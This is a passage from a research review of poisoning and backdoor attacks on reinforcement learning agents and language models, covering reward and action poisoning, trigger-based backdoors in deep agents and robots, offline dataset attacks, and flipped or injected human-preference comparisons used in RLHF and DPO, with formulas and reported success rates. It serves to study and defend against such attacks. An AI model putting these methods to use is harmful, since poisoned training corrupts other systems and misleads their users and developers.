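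Finding the smallest change to the transitions that succeeds is also harder. Changing transitions changes how often the agent visits each state, and those frequencies multiply the transition probabilities in the constraints, so the problem is no longer convex. It stays convex if the attacker leaves the transitions of target actions unchanged. In the four-state simulations on a known environment, reward attacks worked at every margin, but transition attacks were impossible at margins above 0.85. In a follow-up, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can change both rewards and transitions.

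### Limits on each change

The attacks so far minimise the total change, but an attacker may also have to keep each individual change small to avoid notice. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step:

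new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + δ + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

Here α is the learning rate, r the true reward and δ the attacker's change. If the attacker changes each reward by at most Δ, the discounted sum of rewards changes by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues proved that the table eventually stays within this distance of the true Q-values, however the attacker chooses these changes. By lowering one action's value and raising another's, the attacker can change the difference between them by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), so an attempt to reverse their order fails if the true values differ by more than this.

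In the two-state example, the difference is 1 and γ is 0.9, so an attacker limited to changes below 0.05 cannot make the agent move. Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack is possible above a higher threshold, 0.95 in this example. The true limit may lie anywhere between the two. Here, changing each reward by a fixed amount just over 0.5 is enough, because moving then earns slightly more reward than staying. The thresholds suggest defending agents by designing rewards that make good actions much better than bad ones.

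The attack behind the higher threshold is non-adaptive, meaning its changes to the rewards depend only on the state and action, not on what the agent has learned so far. It can be very slow because the agent must first try the relevant actions. Suppose an agent on a long row of states prefers to go right but chooses between left and right at random 10% of the time. It goes left one time in 20, so the chance of four consecutive moves left is 1 in 160,000. The expected time to visit every state can grow exponentially with the length of the row.

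An adaptive attacker watches the Q-table and chooses each reward change based on its current values. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has learned the true values of 10 for staying and 9 for moving, and its learning rate is 0.1. When it next stays in A, the attacker can subtract 11 from the reward. This lowers the value of staying from 10 to 8.9 in a single update, so moving becomes the preferred action in A.

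The adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues uses such changes to lead the agent to one target state at a time, starting with the one farthest from where the agent begins. At each one, it makes the agent prefer the target action, then preserves that preference while leading the agent to the next. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the changes have to be large, like the 11 in the example, and the attacker can target only a few states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state multiplies one term in the time bound by 20.

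### When rewards have a fixed range

An attacker can succeed by lowering the rewards of non-target actions if there is no limit on how low they can go. But many systems accept only rewards in a fixed range, such as a click recorded as 0 or 1. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this restriction can make it impossible to succeed with only a small amount of tampering. The paper studied agents that act in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and attackers who never interfere with target actions.

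For example, suppose an agent first goes left or right and gets a reward of 0.2 either way. Going right always leads to a rich state, where the target action gives a reward of 0.9. Going left, which the attacker wants, leads to the rich state 20% of the time and otherwise to a poor state, where the target action gives 0.1. In both states, the target action is already the best one. The table shows the agent's expected total reward over both steps.

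| Attack | Going left (target) | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| Report a reward of 0 for going right | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Send the agent left when it chooses right | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Do both | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Report −1 for going right, if the system accepts it | 0.46 | −0.10 |

Lowering the reward for going right to 0 is not enough, because the 0.9 that follows still outweighs the loss, and the attacker may not alter the 0.9 because it belongs to a target action. Replacing the agent's choice of action produces only a tie. Doing both works because going right no longer takes the agent to the high-reward state more often, and the agent also loses the 0.2.

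Rangi and colleagues proved that the combined attack can force any target policy on any learner whose regret grows in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total amount of tampering also grows in proportion to √T, and no attack can guarantee success if its tampering grows more slowly. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment's rewards or transitions, but must be able to override the agent's actions, which requires much deeper access than falsifying its rewards.

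Their impossibility result rules out only attacks that change the rewards by a small total amount. In the example, an attacker could also raise the reward for going left from 0.2 to 1, which would make going left worth 1.26. But the agent would then go left in nearly every episode, and the attacker would have to add 0.8 to the reward each time.

In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2021) studied attacks that change only the agent's actions. Their guarantees hold only for some target policies. For other targets, the attack may fail, or the number of actions it must change may grow in proportion to time.

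### A test for cheap attacks

These results identify cases where reward poisoning works and cases where it fails, but leave others undecided. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a condition that decides every case for environments called linear Markov decision processes. In these environments, each action a in each state s has d numerical features, written φ(s, a). The reward at step h is the inner product φ(s, a) · θₕ, where θₕ is a list of d weights, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An environment in which each state-action pair has its own feature is a special case.

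They call an environment attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes it follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of its T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. The test is to find weights θ†ₕ for a poisoned reward that give the target policy the largest possible gap ε:

max over ε and θ† of ε, subject to

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a
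2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the Q-value under the poisoned rewards. The first two constraints apply at each step to every state the target policy can reach at that step. The optimization problem is a convex program, so a computer can solve it efficiently for finitely many states and actions. The environment is attackable exactly when the largest gap, ε*, is positive.

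The first constraint makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ε. It doesn't apply to states that the target policy never reaches, because an agent following that policy won't choose an action there. The second keeps the rewards of target actions at their true values, so the attacker changes no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the weights, and therefore how far the attacker can move any reward.

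If ε* is positive, the attacker reports the poisoned rewards whenever the agent departs from the target. Each departure adds to the agent's regret, so the share of episodes in which a no-regret learner departs shrinks toward zero. Each departure also adds a bounded amount to the attack's cost, so the total cost grows more slowly than T.

The other direction is harder to prove. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits Q-values by linear regression and adds a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain. Suppose an attack whose total budget grows more slowly than T made this learner follow the target almost always. The learner's records of the target actions would then grow in proportion to T, so the attack could hardly change its estimates for them. Yet the learner would still have to rate the target actions at least as highly as the alternatives. One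 could then construct weights from its estimates that satisfy all three constraints with a gap of zero or more. If ε* is negative, no such weights exist, so neither does such an attack. A separate, shorter argument covers a gap of exactly zero, where no poisoned rewards of the permitted form make the target strictly better than its alternatives.

A negative result therefore means that at least one no-regret learner resists attacks that change the rewards little in total, but other learners in the same environment might not. The proof also uses a version of LSVI-UCB with stronger regularisation than the original, which keeps the fitted weights small.

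### A target that can never win

In an example with one state, one step and three actions, two actions have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target action has (0.5, 0.5). With true weights of (0.8, 0.2), the first two actions have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and the target has a reward of 0.5.

Under any weights, the target's reward is the average of the other two rewards. The second constraint fixes the target's reward at 0.5, so at least one of the others must be 0.5 or more. The attacker can at best make all three equal, which gives ε* = 0. Since the target's reward can't exceed both of the others, this environment is not attackable.

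Reporting a reward of 0 every time the agent tries either alternative would not keep the agent on the target action. The agent fits the weights to all its data, and the many records of a 0.5 reward for the target keep the average of its estimates for the other two actions close to 0.5. If false rewards push one of these estimates down, the other has to go up, and the agent tries that action instead.

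Changing the target's features to (0.4, 0.4) makes the gap negative. The target's reward is then 0.4 and the other two rewards must average 0.5, so ε* = −0.1.

Suppose each action now has its own feature: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and, for the target, (0, 0, 1). The true rewards are still 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, but the attacker can lower the first two to 0 without affecting the third. The gap is then at least 0.5, so the environment is attackable. Shared features protect the agent because honest rewards for the target action also provide evidence about the alternatives. They had the opposite effect in image classifiers, where a poisoned image of a ship could change the predicted label of a frog.

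Separate features remove the obstacle in this one-step problem, but not always in longer ones. In the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, every state and action has its own reward, but the fixed range of rewards is an obstacle. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues calculate a gap of −0.1 for this counterexample.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

Few realistic environments are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find features that make three simulated control tasks approximately linear, then applied their test to these approximations. The attacker wanted a two-legged robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright.

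The learned features differed between training runs, so the test for attackability sometimes classed the same task as vulnerable and sometimes as robust. For each task, the researchers collected 100 versions classed as vulnerable and 100 classed as robust, and attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes. They then checked whether the attacker's cumulative changes to the rewards levelled off and whether the victim learned the target behaviour.

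| Task | Vulnerable: spending levelled off | Vulnerable: target learned | Robust: spending did not level off | Robust: target not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly, but its errors were mostly in classing vulnerable versions as robust. Between 7% and 12% of the versions it classed as robust still learned the attacker's policy. The experiments also can't confirm a claim about unlimited time, because a curve that has not levelled off after 20,000 episodes might do so later.

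A "robust" result applies to one set of learned features rather than to the task itself, since the same robot could be vulnerable or robust depending on the training run. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, which is often not linear. In their conclusion, however, they state more confidently that the test accurately predicts attack success in the original environments. The experiments support using the test to estimate risk, but certifying a deployed agent would require a separate proof that the linear approximation was close enough.

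## Triggers and damaged datasets in deep reinforcement learning

A deep reinforcement learning agent uses a neural network to choose actions from raw observations, such as camera images. A backdoor in such an agent works much like one in an image classifier, except that the trigger causes an action chosen by the attacker (the target action) instead of a wrong label.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the observations during training. At those steps, they raise the reward if the agent takes the target action and lower it otherwise.

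### Fixed bonuses

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted backdoors of this kind in agents learning to play Atari games. At each poisoned step, the agent received a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for any other. Poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data was enough, and defences designed for backdoored classifiers did not work. *BadRL* (Cui and colleagues, 2023) also uses fixed rewards but poisons the steps where the target action would do the most harm. The attacker finds those steps by training a separate network to estimate Q-values, which requires full access to the victim's environment.

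A fixed bonus can fail because the agent also considers later rewards. Suppose a car sees the trigger and can either stop, which ends the episode, or drive on, which brings a reward of 5 at the next step. The attacker wants it to stop. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the poisoned rewards are 1 for stopping and −1 for driving on:

- Stopping is worth 1.
- Driving on is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5.

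The agent drives on. Poisoned rewards of c and −c would make it stop if c were above 2.25, but a larger bonus doesn't always help. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, constructed an environment in which an agent that refuses the target action once can collect the bonus at every later step. With γ = 0.9, refusing is worth −c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 8c and obeying is worth c, however large c is. Refusing is better whenever γ is above 2/3. (The paper gives 1/2 because its calculation does not discount the first of the later bonuses.)

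Fixed bonuses can also distort normal behaviour, since an agent may take a longer route to get more chances to collect them. In a second example from Rathbun and colleagues, a route with one extra step becomes better when γ exceeds 1 − β, where β is the share of steps the attacker poisons. With β at 0.5%, γ must exceed 0.995. But the example assumes the bonus equals the reward for reaching the goal, and a larger bonus would cause the problem at lower values of γ.

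### Setting rewards after the episode

In SleeperNets, the attacker waits until an episode has finished but intervenes before the agent learns from it. By then, they know which rewards followed each step. If V(s′) is the discounted total of the rewards from the next state onwards, the attacker sets the reward at a triggered step to:

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The bracket equals 1 if the agent took the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. The second term cancels the value of everything that follows, so the target action is better by 1 whatever comes later. In the car example, stopping is still worth 1, but the reward for driving on is now −4.5, so driving on is worth −4.5 + 4.5 = 0.

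The attacker also changes the reward at the step before the trigger. If s is the original state and s⁺ is the same state with the trigger, that reward becomes:

r′ = r − γV(s⁺) + γV(s)

This gives the earlier step the same value it would have had without the attack. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, with exact values of V, the best policy under the poisoned rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise performs optimally in the original environment. In practice, attackers have to estimate V from individual episodes, and a deep agent may not find the best policy, so the proof does not guarantee that an attack will succeed.

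The attack was tested on agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting experience and updating the network. The versions of TrojDRL and BadRL in the table could not override the agent's actions, and all three attacks used simple hand-made triggers. Each figure is an attack's success rate at its best setting, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Budget, share of steps | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
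|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Robot navigation | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Merging on a motorway | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

Without the trigger, agents poisoned with SleeperNets earned at least 96.5% as much as unpoisoned agents in every task, while TrojDRL reduced performance in car racing to 26.6% of normal.

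Car racing also gives the clearest evidence that cancelling later rewards helps. With the larger of two bonuses, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time when Rathbun and colleagues included the term that cancels later rewards, but only 22.3% of the time when they left it out. In the motorway task, a large bonus was enough without the term, so the advantage over TrojDRL there must have come from something else, such as the correction to the preceding reward.

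### When rewards have limits

SleeperNets can require arbitrarily large reward changes, which Rathbun and colleagues describe as its main limitation. A victim could look for outliers or reject any reward outside the environment's normal range.

Suppose the car's rewards must lie between 0 and 5. The attacker can report 5 for stopping and 0 for driving on. If driving on leads to a reward of 5 at the next step only, it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the attack narrowly succeeds. But if it leads to a reward of 5 at each of the next two steps, it is worth 4.5 + 4.05 = 8.55, and no permitted reward can make stopping better.

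*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gets around this limit by falsifying actions. After the agent drives on and collects its rewards, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and changes the stored action to "stop". The agent then learns from a record in which stopping led to a return of 8.55, although every reward is within the normal range. When it later sees the trigger and stops, the episode ends and it receives none of those rewards.

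The paper compares this attack with TrojDRL and SleeperNets in seven environments, limiting all three to rewards within the range the attacker had already seen. The new attack succeeded 100% of the time in the Atari games Frogger and Pacman while poisoning 0.3% of the steps. It was the only one whose success rate rose consistently with the poisoning budget.

Backdoors were harder to plant in the motorway task. According to the paper, this may be because the task's reward limits allow only positive values, agents learn it very quickly, and a crash ends the episode immediately. Designers may therefore be able to make agents harder to backdoor through their choice of rewards and episode rules.

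### Choosing the trigger and its timing

Inserting the trigger too early can stop the agent from learning its task. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned an agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from the start of training. The attack success rate rose quickly, but normal performance stayed near zero throughout training.

Their own attack begins once the agent's performance has levelled off. The attacker then finds the sensor reading that most influences the agent's actions and searches for the value of that reading that most strongly produces the target action. Against PPO agents, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time in Hopper and between 97.1% and 99.9% in three other control tasks. The attacker has to know the environment well and be able to follow the agent's progress.

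Backdoors with more complex effects may be less reliable. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the US research programme's evaluation team had early success with simple triggers, but got mixed results when it tried to make agents turn against their task later or to plant backdoors in multi-agent systems.

### Why rare records matter in recorded data

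In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, a deep agent cannot try an action to see its effect, so it depends on the dataset's coverage, meaning how well the records represent the situations its policy will encounter. Driving data, for example, might contain thousands of examples of going straight but very few of sharp turns.

Researchers measure poor coverage with the concentrability coefficient:

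C = max over s, a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d is how often the policy takes action a in state s, and μ is how often that pair occurs in the data. Suppose a policy makes sharp turns in 1% of its steps, but only 0.05% of the records show one, so the ratio d/μ is 20. An attacker who alters four-fifths of those records raises the ratio to 100 by changing 0.04% of the dataset. Altering the same number of records of straight driving would barely affect coverage.

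A standard result limits the average error in the agent's Q-values to 2RCε/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the learner's error on the recorded data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) extends this to sequences of actions. Over l steps, the ratio C grows to at most Cˡ, so a ratio of 2 at each of five steps can become 32. Actual errors may grow much less than this upper limit. The definition of the ratio leaves out sequences that never occur in the data, so it does not strictly cover an attack that removes a sequence completely.

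Their attack aims to make rare behaviour disappear:

1. Group similar pairs of states and actions into clusters. For Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, there were eight.
2. Write each run of five steps as a list of clusters and merge consecutive repeats, which gives a pattern such as "straight, turn, straight".
3. Count the patterns and select the rarest, up to the poisoning budget.
4. Change the states and actions in those runs by at most 5%, choosing the changes that turn each rare pattern into the most common pattern possible.

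The next table shows the average return of agents trained with CQL, an offline algorithm that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the dataset. The attacker could poison up to 1% of the data. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker first trains an agent on the clean data, then clusters the agent's internal features instead of the raw records.

| Task | Clean data | Poisoned, raw records | Poisoned, learned features |
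|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,132 | 438 | 263 |
| Hopper | 3,158 | 380 | 234 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 4,822 | 626 | 513 |
| Carla, a driving simulator | 191 | 61 | 30 |

The two versions reduced return by an average of 83% and 90% across four learning algorithms and these tasks. One of the algorithms was behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions without estimating Q-values, so errors in those estimates are not the only cause of the damage. An attacker with access to only 1% of the Walker2D data reduced CQL's return by 70%.

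Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which sequences to poison. Poisoning rare sequences did more damage than poisoning random ones or those with high Q-values, probably because many high-value sequences are common and the agent has plenty of other examples to learn from. Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than disguising them as common ones, so the loss of rare examples explains only part of the damage. The altered records also give the agent false information about common situations.

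### Backdoors in recorded data

*BAFFLE* (2022) planted backdoors through datasets, so the attacker did not need access to the training process. The method added a trigger to randomly chosen records, replaced their actions with bad ones and assigned high rewards to those bad actions. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argued that random selection wastes most of the poisoning budget, because some records affect learning much more than others.

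Their attacker trains a Q-network on the clean dataset and calculates each record's temporal-difference error:

|r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

The attacker poisons the 5% of records with the largest errors. In these records, the outcome differs greatly from the network's prediction, so training on them changes the Q-values a lot. The trigger sets one sensor reading to a high but valid value and leaves related readings unchanged, which produces an unusual combination. The attacker chooses a new action that has a low Q-value but is close to recorded behaviour, because CQL lowers the Q-values of actions that are far from it.

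The table shows average returns for CQL agents trained on standard datasets of moderately skilled behaviour. In the last column, the attacker chose records at random but did everything else the same way.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 20 steps | Random records, trigger every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 2,972 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 3,310 |
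| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,031 |

Choosing which records to poison made a large difference in Walker2d and Hopper, but only when the trigger appeared often. When it appeared every 20 steps, the Walker2d agent lost less than 8% of its return. When it appeared every 10 steps, BAFFLE reduced that agent's return to 1,336 using twice the budget. Zhao and colleagues got similar results on Walker2d with agents trained by two other offline algorithms, IQL and BCQ, whose returns fell by 90% and 82%.

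These experiments cast some doubt on the idea that agents depend on a few informative records. When Zhao and colleagues overwrote the 5% of records with the largest errors, normal performance hardly suffered. At 10%, the return without the trigger fell to 2,382 in Walker2d and 937 in Hopper. Records with large errors are evidently less essential than the rare patterns that Zhou and colleagues targeted seem to be. The trigger may also limit the harm by letting the network separate the altered records from normal ones.

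### Certificates for offline agents

*COPA* (2022) was the first method to certify offline agents. It uses a majority vote, as Levine and Feizi did for images, but each voter is a policy trained on a separate group of recorded episodes, so the certificates are measured in poisoned episodes instead of poisoned images. The policies vote on every action, and two other versions of the method also count votes from several recent steps.

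A certificate for one action guarantees little about the agent's total reward, since a single changed decision can lead to states where the votes are different. *COPA* therefore also gives a lower bound on total reward. To calculate it, the defender must consider every action the attacker could force and where each one leads. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million sequences of actions.

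Counting in episodes also limits what such a certificate can cover. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. An attacker who changes 1% of the steps, in runs of five, can alter 2,000 runs, enough to affect every episode. The vote then guarantees nothing, even though 99% of the steps are clean.

### A wheeled robot and printed patches

In most simulations, the attacker can put an identical trigger into the agent's observations every time. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers using a camera and a laser distance sensor. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor but could not change the laser readings, so the same patch appeared alongside different readings on each run.

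They trained the agents in a simulator, poisoning 5% of the steps, and then ran them on the real robot. The task was to reach a goal without a collision. The patch was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle.

| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Obeyed the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | Not applicable |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
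| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets did worst, although it had succeeded every time in its own simulations. The new attack trains the agent on many different patches from an image generator, so the agent learns to respond to a family of patterns. It also varies the patches' size and lighting, and poisons the steps that most affect the agent's learning. Using a single fixed patch reduced the success rate to 43.4%, and choosing which steps to poison at random reduced it to 51.6%.

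The comparison isn't entirely fair. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add visual triggers to the training data, but their algorithm also updates the policy directly to produce the chosen movement, which requires control of the training code. Direct updates can't explain BadRL's whole advantage, because the version with a fixed patch also used them and did worse.

### A robot arm and three bad demonstrations

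In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) attacked a robot arm that follows written instructions. Its model, smolVLA, learns by imitating recorded demonstrations and receives no rewards. The task was to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square.

They made each poisoned demonstration from a clean one by repeating its first camera frame, adding the trigger word "!Imperio" to the instruction and replacing every movement with the same fixed arm position. They then trained three models on the same 320 clean demonstrations, adding no poisoned demonstrations for the first, one for the second and three for the third. They tested each model in 30 trials without the trigger word and 90 with it.

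| Poisoned demonstrations | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned demonstrations, the arm moved to the fixed position and stayed there. With one, it still made roughly the right movements but usually failed the task. The trigger worked at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, although it had appeared only at the beginning during training.

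The unfamiliar word also impaired the unpoisoned model, so the effect of the poisoning is the fall from 27.8% to 0%, not from 50%. Bühler and Schutera tested only one task and one trigger word. They trained one model for each number of poisons, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

They note that a public collection of robot data had about 22,900 episodes, so 1% would be roughly 230. Nobody yet knows whether an attack on such a collection would need that many. If robot models behave like the language models that Souly and colleagues tested, the number of poisoned episodes needed would depend little on the amount of clean data.

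### What each attacker needs to reach

These attacks require very different kinds of access.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE, CS-GBA, rare patterns, robot arm | Recorded data | The dataset, before training |
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards during an episode | The simulator or the training process |
| BadRL | Observations and rewards during an episode | The same, plus full access to the environment to train a Q-network |
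| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards after an episode | The training process |
| Adversarial Inception | Observations, actions and rewards | The training process |
| Wheeled robot | Observations and the policy's updates | The training code |

Attacks on recorded data are the easiest to carry out without access to the victim's computer, because developers often use datasets that other people have published. But CS-GBA assumes access to the whole dataset, which someone contributing a few episodes would not have. The robot arm attack requires only the ability to contribute data, because the attacker can make poisoned data from any clean demonstration.

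A simulator sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions, so someone who controls the simulator could carry out TrojDRL's attack without altering the training code. They could not carry out SleeperNets this way, because a simulator can't change rewards it has already sent. *UBA-ORL* (2026) lists a recent attack called Daze that works through the simulator and changes no rewards, so checking rewards alone would not expose it.

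Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into the machine where the agent is training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) attacked less directly, by hiding a backdoor in the rollout buffer, the code that stores an agent's experience between updates. Developers often download this code and rarely inspect it. Every agent trained with it acquires the backdoor, and retraining with the same code does not remove the backdoor.

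## Poisoning the human preferences used to train language models

The agents described so far got their rewards from an environment or copied recorded behaviour. No environment scores a chatbot's answers, so developers ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and train the model on their choices. An attacker can flip labels, swapping the preferred and rejected answers, or add new comparisons.

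### Two ways to learn from comparisons

In the two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer y a score r(y). The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to write answers with high scores while staying close to a reference model π_ref. The best policy is:

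π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Solving the last formula for r(y) gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, which cancels when two scores are subtracted. The developer can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly, by minimising this loss for each pair in which people preferred y to z:

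−log σ(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(z)/π_ref(z)))

An attacker who flips 10% of the preference labels at random weakens the learned preference but does not reverse it. Suppose annotators prefer polite answers to rude ones 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. After the flips, the observed rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the gap falls to 1.52. With β = 0.5 and a reference model that is polite half the time, the trained policy would be polite 95.4% of the time instead of 98.8%.

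An attacker can reverse a preference on one topic by concentrating label flips there. If the topic makes up 1% of the comparisons, flipping just over half of its labels at random is enough, which changes about 0.5% of the data. An attacker who flips only the labels that favour polite answers needs just over 40% of the topic's labels, or 0.4% of the data. These figures assume the topic is separate from the rest, but a real reward model shares parameters across topics, so clean comparisons on similar subjects may counteract the flips.

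*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and flips some or all of them. Other attacks target a general trait rather than a topic. *RLHFPoison* (2023) made reward models favour longer answers by flipping pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. It flipped only pairs whose two answers received almost equal scores from a clean reward model.

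### Steering what a model mentions

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added comparisons instead of flipping labels. Their aim was to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. They had another language model rewrite good answers to include the mention, then added three kinds of pair:

- The rewritten answer beats an answer that people had rejected.
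- The rewritten answer beats one that mentions the same name with the opposite sentiment.
- The rejected answer also beats the one with the opposite sentiment.

They poisoned two public datasets. Stanford Human Preferences has 349,000 training comparisons taken from Reddit votes, and the part of HH-RLHF they used has 44,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. The added pairs equalled 1% of the first dataset and 4.6% of the second. The table shows how often the reward model scored a rewritten answer above the good answer it came from, averaged over six names.

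| Dataset | Sentiment | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

The poisoned reward models' training data did not include this comparison. On ordinary comparisons, they were as accurate as the clean models, at about 72%. The effect on the Reddit data is smaller than it first appears, because the clean reward model already scored the rewritten answers higher more than 60% of the time.

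Baumgärtner and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, an 11-billion-parameter model, on the preferred answers, including the poisoned ones. In each of three further rounds, the policy generated 32 answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the answers the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Attacks succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, name and sentiment.

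Positive mentions were much easier to produce than negative ones. They appeared in at least 95% of top-ranked answers for all six names on HH-RLHF and for four of six on the Reddit data. In five of the negative cases, the rate was 3% or less. People would soon notice a model that praises Coca-Cola in reply to almost every question, and Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive.

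### A preference the policy never acts on

Some attacks misled the reward model but not the policy. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model preferred the poisoned answer at least 82.8% of the time. They always succeeded when the policy produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. These thresholds come from 24 attacks on one language model, so they are only a rough guide.

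The second threshold makes sense because a reward model can choose only among answers that the policy writes. If each answer has a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, at least one of 32 independent answers will contain it about 82% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to about 3%, so the reward model rarely has a poisoned answer to choose.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model rank answers from the poisoned policies. It chose few poisoned answers until most of the answers it ranked were poisoned. They therefore suggest using different data sources for fine-tuning and for the reward model, so that one poisoned source cannot affect both. They did not train a policy on the clean model's choices, which would have tested this defence more fully.

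Models trained with DPO can also learn to prefer an answer without often writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs trained models to express a negative view of AI when a trigger appeared. The attack made the models give such answers more often, but the learned preference carried over only partly to what they wrote. DPO's loss depends on the relative probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so training can make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one while a third answer remains a thousand times more likely than either.

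### How much models differ

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models on HH-RLHF with 3% of the data poisoned. In the poisoned pairs, the prompt ended with a trigger, "What do you think?", and the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured how much more often a poisoned model mentioned the target after the trigger than a clean model did.

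The average increase ranged from 0.67 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.90 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Llama-2 family, the larger model was much harder to poison, with an increase of 12 points compared with 67 for the smaller one.

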